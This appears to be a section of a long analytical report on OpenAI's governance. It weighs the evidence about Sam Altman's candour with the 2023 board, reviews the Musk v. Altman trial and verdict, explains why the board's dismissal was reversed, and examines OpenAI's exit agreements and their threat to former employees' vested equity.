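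Sutskever's secrecy is understandable if he was right about Altman, but it meant that nobody who might have contradicted the memo read it before the board voted. Besides the directors, Mira Murati was the only person at OpenAI he thought he had probably shown it to, and she was the source of most of it.

He testified that most or all of the screenshots came from her, including texts between Altman and Brockman and her own review of Altman. Several of the claims came from her too:

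- The memo included a claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, and she was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it.
- It also included a claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him that as well. Sutskever sat on a board with Brockman and did not ask him.
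- One section accused Altman of subtle retaliation against Murati for giving him feedback. Diane Yoon, a colleague, had been present at meetings between the two. Sutskever never spoke to her.

When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had fully believed what Murati told him.

Evidence is second-hand when a witness reports what somebody else claims to have seen or heard. If Sutskever swears that Murati told him Altman had lied, he is testifying only to what Murati said, and his testimony would be honest even if she had misunderstood Altman. Each person who passes a story on may misunderstand it, and the Y Combinator story passed through at least two people before it reached Sutskever's memo. Paul Graham, who was there, later contradicted it.

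Screenshots are partly an exception, because a text message written by Altman is evidence of what he wrote, no matter who forwards it. But someone chose which messages to forward, and the ones before and after might change the meaning. A message in which Murati describes a conversation with Altman is still only her account, although it helps that she wrote it at the time and not three years later for a lawsuit.

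The memo is good evidence that a very senior colleague distrusted Altman and that the directors had serious questions to ask. It is much weaker evidence of what Altman said when Sutskever wasn't present. Sutskever himself came to roughly this view, calling second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". That seems right, and it is awkward for the directors, who dismissed Altman without such an investigation.

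Some of what Sutskever alleged was first-hand. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded him as chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever knew directly what Altman had told him, but not necessarily what Altman had told Pachocki. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had perceived it as lying, but Sutskever's own lawyer ended the questioning before he answered.

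Sutskever's motives are mixed. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes him as spending about a year collecting evidence, which would suggest that the memo was part of a campaign. In the deposition, though, he said that he collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them. He seems to have wanted Altman removed for a long time, but to have looked for supporting evidence late and fairly hurriedly.

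Sutskever also had a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. He put his stake at roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Neither fact gives him a reason to exaggerate his claims against its chief executive. But he now runs his own AI company, Safe Superintelligence, so his interests are mixed.

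### A hundred interviews

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their investigation of Altman in The New Yorker on 6 April 2026, a few weeks before the Musk trial began. In a thread quoted in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow wrote that they had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained more than 200 pages of documents. The documents included Sutskever's memos and notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

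Accounts of the papers' length differ. Farrow said the whole collection was 200-odd pages, while Tech Brew attributes more than 200 pages to Amodei's notes alone and lists Sutskever's memos separately. The 52 pages in the deposition cover only the memo about Altman, not the one about Brockman. The discrepancy matters little, except that a page count is a poor guide to the number of independent accusations.

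A hundred interviews can show whether distrust of Altman was widespread or confined to a few directors, and it seems to have been fairly widespread. But they can't add witnesses to a private conversation. If twenty colleagues heard from Murati that Altman had misreported the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, all twenty accounts would still depend on one witness.

Amodei's notes are more independent than most of the material. He left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so he was not relying on Murati's 2023 screenshots, and he wrote the notes before he had a competing company to promote. But he was in a dispute of his own at the time. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he testified that Amodei's conditions seemed unfair to him overall. The notes also can't confirm anything about GPT-4 or the Deployment Safety Board, because OpenAI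 and Microsoft only set up that process in 2021.

Farrow and Marantz also printed defences of Altman. Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* recounts that some colleagues credited him with OpenAI's growth and thought him highly effective, and that others saw what his critics considered a fault as the speed a competitive industry demands. These defences concern whether he is a good chief executive. They don't contradict any particular allegation, since a person can be both effective and careless with the truth.

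### Witnesses under oath

In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business and enriched themselves. He wanted $150 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm, and Altman's removal. The trial was not about whether Altman had lied to his board, but his honesty mattered because the two sides gave incompatible accounts of what they had agreed years before. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Mint.

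Much of the testimony on honesty was general. Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior" that called Altman's honesty and openness into question and included resisting the board's oversight. McCauley described a "toxic culture of lying" and many small interactions that made her doubt what Altman told the board. In Piedmont Exedra's account, the board was hearing about a toxic culture in which others copied Altman's behaviour, so that part of her evidence was probably second-hand, though she had experienced the small interactions herself.

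Mint reports that both women said Altman misled them by telling them a new model had cleared its safety review when it hadn't. If they meant the three enhancements to GPT-4, then two sworn witnesses who heard the statement themselves now support an allegation that had rested on Keach Hagey's reporting. But Mint does not identify the model, and the sentence could just as well be a compressed version of McCauley's confusing evidence about GPT-4 Turbo.

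That article says Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, but the Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times says she was talking about Altman. Reuters is almost certainly right, because Musk left the board in 2018 and Murati was describing working for Altman. Press reports of testimony are second-hand, and a reporter who confused the two men might also have confused two safety reviews.

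Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, supported the complaint about ChatGPT, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication". She had an obvious interest in the case, as she works for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and is the mother of four of his children. That interest makes little difference here, because her evidence agrees with McCauley's and OpenAI has defended the launch as unremarkable rather than claiming that the board knew about it.

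Musk's interest, as the owner of a rival, was equally clear, and his lawyers had good reason to play the most damaging parts of each deposition. Murati also runs a competitor. She testified that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others, but she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors in 2023 for a fuller justification of his dismissal. Her support for him makes it unlikely that she invented the allegations to get rid of him.

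She said she supported Altman's return because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", which doesn't show that she thought him honest. According to Reuters, Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". Both accounts can be true, since she could have discussed his removal without ending up wanting it, but her opinion of Altman in the autumn of 2023 was probably less settled than her support for his return suggests.

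Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyers used the evidence of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to challenge his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations and attributed the trouble with the board to "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

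Altman has denied intent under oath. Only he knows directly what he intended, and he has the most to lose by admitting it. He could also have told the directors something untrue about a safety review while believing it was true. Cross-examination can expose contradictions in such an account, but it can seldom establish what someone knew on a particular day in 2022 unless the lawyer has a message from that day to show the witness.

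### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit one has no right to).

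The jury was advisory, so the final decision was up to Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict at once and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that a written ruling was to follow. The jurors did not reach the question of whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, or OpenAI's argument that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff should count against him.

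The verdict did not address whether Altman was candid with OpenAI's directors. To decide whether Musk had sued too late, the jurors considered harm he might have suffered before cut-off dates that ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. ChatGPT came out after those dates, in November 2022, and the disputes over GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo arose around the same time or later. Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury could have found that OpenAI broke its promises as a charity without deciding what Altman told the directors about a safety review.

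Both sides claimed more than the verdict supported. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The jury found neither of these things, and its verdict does not make Murati's testimony any stronger or weaker.

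Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle because the date his time to sue ran out is a question of fact. Fortune quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. In July 2026, International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal to the Ninth Circuit in a separate lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. On the charity case, it reported only Musk's promise to appeal. A successful appeal would revive his claims about the charity, but Altman's dealings with the old board would again be a side issue.

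### Grading the claims

In the table below, a claim counts as admitted if Altman or OpenAI accepts it. Press reports rank lower than sworn testimony, particularly when the sources are anonymous. Sworn claims can still be disputed, so the last column gives the reply.

| Claim | Grade | Basis | Reply or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust between Altman and the old board broke down | Admitted | OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review | OpenAI has not explained the cause |
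| Altman was the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund | Admitted | OpenAI's statement in 2024 | OpenAI denies that he had a financial interest in it |
| Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its launch | Sworn, first-hand | McCauley, with support from Zilis | Taylor and Summers say it was a research project using an older model |
| Altman told Murati that the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review, and Kwon told her something different | Sworn, first-hand | Murati | She did not hear what Kwon had told Altman |
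| Altman told directors that a safety review had been cleared when it hadn't | Sworn, apparently first-hand | Toner and McCauley, as Mint summarises them | The model is uncertain, and Altman denies trying to deceive the board |
| Altman misrepresented McCauley's view of Toner to another director | Sworn, probably second-hand | McCauley | Altman apologised for how he handled the matter but admitted no falsehood |
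| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Second-hand, disputed | Sutskever's memo, through Murati and Lightcap | Graham denies that the firm fired him |
| Altman and Brockman did not mention the India test at a six-hour board meeting | Press report | Hagey | No first-hand evidence of what Altman knew by then |
| The WilmerHale review was designed to limit transparency | Reported anonymously | Sources of The New Yorker | OpenAI says the lawyers had the resources and authority they needed |
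| Altman knowingly deceived the board | Disputed | Inference from the claims above, and the opinion of former directors | Altman denies it under oath |

The allegation that Altman said a safety review had been cleared when it hadn't would be the easiest to settle. If it concerns the three enhancements to GPT-4, the Deployment Safety Board should have a record of which ones it approved and when. Microsoft, whose staff sat on that board, presumably has a copy. The record would show whether Altman's statement was true, but not what he believed when he made it.

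## Why the power to dismiss the chief executive was not enough

In November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Altman. Lawyers at WilmerHale later accepted that the decision was within the directors' discretion. Five days after the board announced the dismissal, Altman was set to return as chief executive and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

A board has formal authority if it has the legal right to make a decision, and effective authority if it can also make that decision last. Effective authority depends on the cooperation of the people who must carry out the decision, fund it or work under it. Most boards have both, so the difference is easy to miss. If the directors of a supermarket chain dismiss the chief executive, for example, the shops still open the next morning and very few cashiers leave to work for the former chief executive at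 a competitor.

### Five days in November

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November. That night they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. GeekWire, a technology news site that reconstructed the week from court filings, reports that Murati called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, only 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied much of its computing power but had no seat on the board.

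At noon on Friday the directors dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that, after a "deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The announcement gave no examples. The directors also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers.

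By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later put the cost of hiring the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the equity they had not yet earned. Staff who follow a dismissed boss usually give up money, and Microsoft was preparing to cover most of that loss.

OpenAI's staff also had a tender offer pending, which would let them sell some of their equity to investors. Shares in a company with no staff would sell for very little, so employees waiting to sell had a reason to want the crisis over quickly. Altman's return probably looked like the quickest way to end it.

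On Sunday the directors said they stood by their decision and that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their supervision of the company. Murati told Nadella she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently referring to the directors' statement. Judging by her texts with Altman, she had already tried to rehire him. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

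By Monday morning a petition was circulating in which staff threatened to leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the board gave way. More than 750 employees signed it within days. Murati's name came first, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too.

Even then, the directors kept all their formal authority. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still a majority of the four remaining directors, and Sutskever was the only signatory with a vote. The board also had other options, at least in theory. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a possible merger, which did not go ahead.

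On Tuesday, Altman negotiated his return while texting Microsoft's executives about who should oversee him. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who once ran Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman then proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo, under which he would be chief executive but not a director. OpenAI announced the deal that night.

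Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board had the formal power to do so, but using it would have been risky, because the old directors were considering names that Altman had discussed with Microsoft, which was offering to hire OpenAI's staff.

Fortune (2023) called the result a "more favorable board" for Altman. But the old directors were not completely defeated, since D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman lost their seats, and Altman had to accept an investigation. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers "too risky" because Summers would have a say in Altman's future, which suggests Microsoft did not expect him simply to take Altman's side.

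### Why the directors said so little

WilmerHale later interviewed the old board's advisers, but legal advice normally stays private unless the client reveals it. A cautious lawyer would probably have told the directors to say as little as possible, because an executive whom a board publicly calls a liar may sue, and the board might then have to prove every detail it has published. The phrase "not consistently candid" reads as if it was written with a lawsuit in mind. Altman also texted Murati that weekend that the directors might be "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me".

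Confidentiality also made it hard for the directors to explain the dispute over the three GPT-4 enhancements, because they would have had to describe the results of a safety review that OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

The directors also had executives to protect. If they had published the claim that Altman misreported legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo, he would have known at once that it came from Murati or from Jason Kwon, the lawyer, because he had made the statement to one of them about the other. Murati still worked with Altman's allies and had not agreed to be a public witness. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the dismissal. By Monday, Murati's name headed the petition against the directors, and they were keeping quiet about her role.

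The need for secrecy before the vote made this worse. If one of the four had changed sides, the board would have split three to three, and anyone they consulted might have warned Altman. The directors could therefore do little to prepare staff or Microsoft for the news, and afterwards they had to explain themselves to people who were already angry.

Toner also came under pressure to resign. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members* that Toner told The Wall Street Journal a company lawyer had warned her the dismissal might bring the company down. By her account, the lawyer also said she would breach her fiduciary duties (a director's legal duties of care and loyalty) if she didn't resign immediately. She called this an "intimidation tactic".

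The lawyer was right that directors who wreck an organisation through carelessness may well breach their duties. But OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission, so anyone alleging a breach also had to show that the company's likely collapse would harm the mission. Directors need independent legal advice in such a dispute, because a company lawyer works every day with the executives whose jobs are at stake.

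### What silence cost them

The directors asked staff to accept a serious accusation on trust, and many staff had little reason to trust them. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings. Altman, by contrast, had led the company through the success of ChatGPT.

Other people soon supplied the explanations that the directors had not given. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account of the calls is second-hand, but it shows what the directors believed they were facing. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement in which many members worry about dangerous AI. Toner denied that the directors had acted to slow OpenAI down, but only after she had left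 the board.

The directors gave Nadella no reason to hesitate before backing Altman. He testified that he never received a specific explanation beyond the public statement. He might have backed Altman even if he had received one, because Microsoft had taken what he called "a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire reports from the trial.

Khaleej Times reports that Murati pressed the board for fuller reasons, but she texted Altman early on Monday that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". Perhaps she found the reasons inadequate, or wanted some that she could repeat to staff. Toner thinks Murati was waiting to see which side would win, when her own support could have decided it: "she didn't realize that she was the wind." That seems a little unfair to someone who had less than a day's notice, but Toner is probably right about how much Murati's support mattered.

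### The case that no board could have won

Some people conclude from that week that the board of an AI company cannot hold a popular chief executive to account at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A board controls a chief executive mainly through a believable threat to dismiss him.
2. An AI company depends on its researchers, its computing power and its funding, and the people who provide these can withdraw them.
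3. They will do so if the board dismisses a chief executive they would rather keep, especially if another company can take them in at once.
4. The board would then control little more than the company's name, while the same people did the same work somewhere else.
5. Directors who care about the mission will reverse the dismissal before that happens, and the chief executive knows it.

If all five are true, the threat is empty and the chief executive can safely ignore it.

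The second premise needs qualifying, because a company still owns its models and code when its researchers leave. That ownership would have helped OpenAI's board less than most boards, since Microsoft had a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology.

Toner rejected the thinking behind the fifth premise. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalls Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the answer at that point was "definitely" no.

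Toner's principle is defensible, because a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe should be willing to close a company that makes it dangerous. But it fit the facts of that week badly, because Microsoft was ready to hire everyone, so destroying OpenAI would have moved the work to a company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. The old directors eventually gave way, and Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, takes this as a sign that they wanted to preserve the company.

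The third premise is harder to judge, because signing the petition did not necessarily mean trusting Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She testified that Altman's return seemed the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate" (SarkariForms). Sutskever also said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026), and he had written his memo against Altman only weeks earlier.

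Some staff may have signed under pressure. A forum commenter on *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* describes people who did not fully support the letter but felt overwhelming pressure to sign, guesses that they were a minority, and calls money "a huge factor". The comment is anonymous and hard to check, but it would be surprising if nobody had felt that way. In the passages Field quotes, the signatories attack the dismissal process and the replacement of Murati, but do not say that Altman had been honest with the board.

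The petition is therefore poor evidence that staff thought the accusations false. But Campbell's reason strengthens the argument against relying on boards. She could support Altman's return without trusting him, as long as she expected enough other people to leave if he didn't come back. Each new signature made the company's collapse more likely and gave the next person a better reason to sign, so a minority of committed supporters might have been enough to set off the rest.

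### Whether a better-prepared board would have won

Many people blame the directors rather than the limits of their power. Nadella called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Sutskever, who took part, testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters". That account is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the announcement, although the directors had been discussing Altman for weeks. They seem to have thought much more about whether to dismiss him than about what would happen afterward.

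In *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, Mowshowitz (2024) recounts the milder view of Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI. Achiam thought the directors meant well but made the wrong decision, and that even if it had been right, they owed staff and others a clear and convincing explanation. Mowshowitz, who is far more critical of Altman, agrees about the explanation and asks why the directors did not get written statements from the two executives who had complained.

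Perhaps the directors had too little they could publish. Much of Sutskever's memo was second-hand. But they had some first-hand evidence if the reporting on Toner's check of the three GPT-4 enhancements is accurate, and she could have described that check without exposing Murati. An internal audit team like the one Schuett proposes would have helped more, because a routine audit report can support a dismissal without any executive having to come forward.

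If the directors had waited two more weeks, they could have interviewed Kwon, obtained a signed statement from Murati and made her appointment conditional on her defending the decision. They could have told staff on Friday about one or two incidents, and promised that the tender offer would go ahead if investors agreed. This would probably have won over some of the people who signed for Campbell's reason, because they wanted OpenAI to survive and Murati's support would have made survival without Altman look possible.

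It's much less clear that the directors would have won. Altman might have learned of the plan during those two weeks. Murati, who later testified that she had wanted him to stay, might have refused. Staff might also have thought that a wrong answer about two approvals did not justify dismissing Altman, who had made their shares so valuable. Microsoft would have depended on OpenAI just as much.

Better preparation would have given the directors a reasonable chance, so the argument that no board could have won goes too far. But a board does need much more than the votes. OpenAI's directors had to persuade employees and a commercial partner within a weekend, with evidence they had gathered in secret, while a rich company offered those employees jobs.

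### Self-governance and the reply

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that an AI company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments need to regulate. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they stood by their decision to dismiss Altman, and saw his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance.

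The financial pressure was large. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment. Murati's notes from 2022 describe a $100 million revenue target as the most-cited goal inside OpenAI, and she testified that Altman thought it important for continued funding from Microsoft. The three independent directors held no equity, and Sutskever, who did, voted with them to dismiss Altman. So in this one case, profit doesn't seem to have decided the directors' vote, though it gave the people around them strong reasons to resist the dismissal.

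Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept the two women's account. They cited the WilmerHale review and said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They agreed that AI needs effective regulation.

The reply doesn't address the argument about self-governance. Even if Altman had been entirely truthful with the old board, its vote to dismiss him would still have been reversed within a week, and a board might need to make such a decision hold against a worse chief executive. Altman's openness with the new directors also isn't strong evidence that he was open with the old ones because, as a commenter on Mowshowitz's article pointed out, he would naturally be forthcoming with a new board at first.

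### The board and safety committee since then

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Sue Desmond-Hellmann also became a director. She was a former head of the Gates Foundation, and Nadella had suggested her in the November texts. Summers resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In May 2026 the Foundation's board had eight members: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Altman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman.

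Campbell had worried that the directors who arrived in 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Nadella was asked at the trial why none of the people he suggested had a safety background, and he said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. The appointment of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who published his statement on joining in September 2026, partly addresses Campbell's concern.

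*OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that when the board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman sat on it with Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman. The chief executive was therefore on the body that was supposed to check his safety decisions. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. OpenAI later said it would make the committee independent.

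Directors who dismissed Altman today could still face a petition from staff and an offer from another company to hire them. The board may find it easier to use a smaller power, such as its right under OpenAI's 2023 safety framework to reverse management's decision on a model. Using that right to delay a release would annoy many employees, but it would not make them choose between their chief executive and their board.

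## Secrecy agreements and the threat to shares already earned

A pending share sale gave OpenAI's staff one reason to want a quick end to the crisis of November 2023. Equity also gave the company power over people who had already left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and warned them that they could otherwise lose equity they had spent years earning. Some of them knew things about the company's safety processes that directors, regulators and reporters wanted to know.

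### Two promises that people confuse

In a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), an employee promises not to reveal confidential information. In a non-disparagement clause, the employee promises not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. Companies often put both promises in one document, which people then call an NDA.

Suppose an engineer who has left an AI company tells a reporter, "I think the chief executive cares more about beating competitors than about safety." An ordinary non-disclosure agreement allows this because she has revealed nothing confidential, but a non-disparagement clause forbids the criticism. If she says instead, "The next model comes out in March and is twice as large as the last one," she breaks only the non-disclosure agreement, because she hasn't criticised anyone. If she reveals that the company skipped half the safety tests on its last model,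 she probably breaks both.

A non-disparagement clause also distorts what outsiders hear, because it lets former employees praise the company but not criticize it. Outsiders can allow for this if they know who has signed, but some contracts also forbid the employee to mention the agreement. She then can't explain why she isn't answering a question, and a reporter may take her silence to mean she has no complaints.

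Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and at first wrote only "I resigned." Outsiders spent several days guessing why before he explained that he had safety concerns. Most people who had left OpenAI were saying nothing. Piper (2024) offered a reason in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She had seen an exit agreement that banned former staff from criticising OpenAI for life, and she reported that even acknowledging the agreement would break it.

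### The exit papers, step by step

Piper's article came out on 17 May 2024, and Vox published many of the underlying documents five days later. OpenAI used more than one version of the papers. The process described below comes from a set that OpenAI (2024) prepared for an employee who had resigned.

The letter confirming the employee's resignation warned that anyone with vested units, OpenAI's share-like form of equity, had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep them. A departing employee who signs such a release gives up the right to sue the company over what happened during the job. Companies often ask for one but usually pay extra for it.

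The release itself had a much shorter deadline and became void if the employee didn't sign within seven days. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that the company needed a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is little time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a contract that may be worth millions of dollars.

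Employees who signed kept the units that had already vested and received nothing else. Tech workers often accept a lower starting salary in exchange for equity, as Business Insider points out, so OpenAI was in effect asking people to make new promises to keep pay for work they had already done. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

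The release went far beyond giving up the right to sue:

- **Confidentiality.** The employee had to keep secret a very wide range of information, including OpenAI's policies, practices, staffing, contract provisions and "philosophies", unless the chief operating officer agreed in writing.
- **Non-disparagement.** The employee could not make disparaging or derogatory statements to anyone in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This also covered OpenAI's directors, officers and investors. There was no exception for true statements and no end date.
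- **Secrecy about the terms.** The employee could discuss the terms only with a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, and was liable if any of them told someone else.
- **Repayment.** If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.

The secrecy wording is slightly less strict than Piper described. It covers the "terms" of the agreement, so a former employee could perhaps have admitted to signing one. But saying "I have promised not to criticise OpenAI" would disclose the term a reporter would most need to know. Piper may also have seen a different version.

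OpenAI could cancel the units under a separate document, its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas was part of the structure through which staff held their equity. Under section 7.5(c), if a departing member did not deliver a general release of claims within 60 days, their units were "cancelled and reduced to zero".

Section 7.5(c) requires only a release of claims and does not mention criticism. An employee with a good lawyer might therefore have sent OpenAI a release without any promise of silence and argued that this was enough to keep the units. This would have been risky, because the company decided whether a release met the condition. OpenAI seems to have used its right to demand a release, which is a fairly ordinary requirement, to obtain a much more unusual promise of silence.

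Vox reports that most former employees gave in. One man refused to sign the first set of papers and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his units and instead told him he could not sell them in any future tender offer unless he signed.

### Why exclusion from a sale matters so much

Shares in a private company have no public market, so a former OpenAI employee who wanted to sell had to find a buyer. The employee would still have needed OpenAI's consent, because section 7.2 of the Aestas agreement barred members from transferring units to anyone without it.

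The units were unlikely to produce much income either. The front page of the agreement carries a warning that the company may never make a profit and may put all its cash into research. Until OpenAI went public or another company bought it, most holders could realistically sell their units only through a tender offer.

A former employee might hold units worth $2 million at the price investors are paying. If OpenAI excludes her from every tender offer, she still owns the units, but she can't use them to buy a house or pay for a lawsuit. Their value to her depends on the chance that OpenAI will one day list its shares or let her sell, and in early 2024 nobody could say when that might be.

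"Nearly worthless" is therefore accurate for someone who needs the money within a few years, but less accurate for someone who can wait. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and a patient holder might eventually make a lot of money. But few people could afford to wait for most of their savings, and OpenAI could exclude former staff while truthfully saying that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

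### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly when it came close to building artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement, even though he believed he would lose his vested equity.

Press reports have put Kokotajlo's units at nearly $2 million, although he said they were hard to value. In a LessWrong discussion that simeon_c started, he estimated that they would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. On those figures, the family would have been left with roughly $350,000.

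He had no particular accusation in mind. He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI in future, wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". A lifelong non-disparagement clause is hard to value partly because employees have to decide, on the day they leave, how much the freedom to speak will be worth to them when the events they might speak about may not have happened yet.

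He probably kept the units in the end. On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. If OpenAI has kept that promise, he lost no units by refusing to sign. But he could not have known this when he refused, and OpenAI made the promise only after the exit papers became public.

Kokotajlo's refusal did not free him to say everything, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI still applied. In June 2024 he helped organise an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks, and he accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build powerful AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the group's charges thin and suggested that the agreements its members had signed might be the reason. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some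 employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Two years later, Rosie Campbell's sworn testimony about the test in India supported him.

Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to avoid the non-disparagement clause. This left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI, but most of the evidence behind that opinion was still confidential. Regulators and directors need evidence more than opinions, so removing non-disparagement clauses helps them less than it helps former employees.

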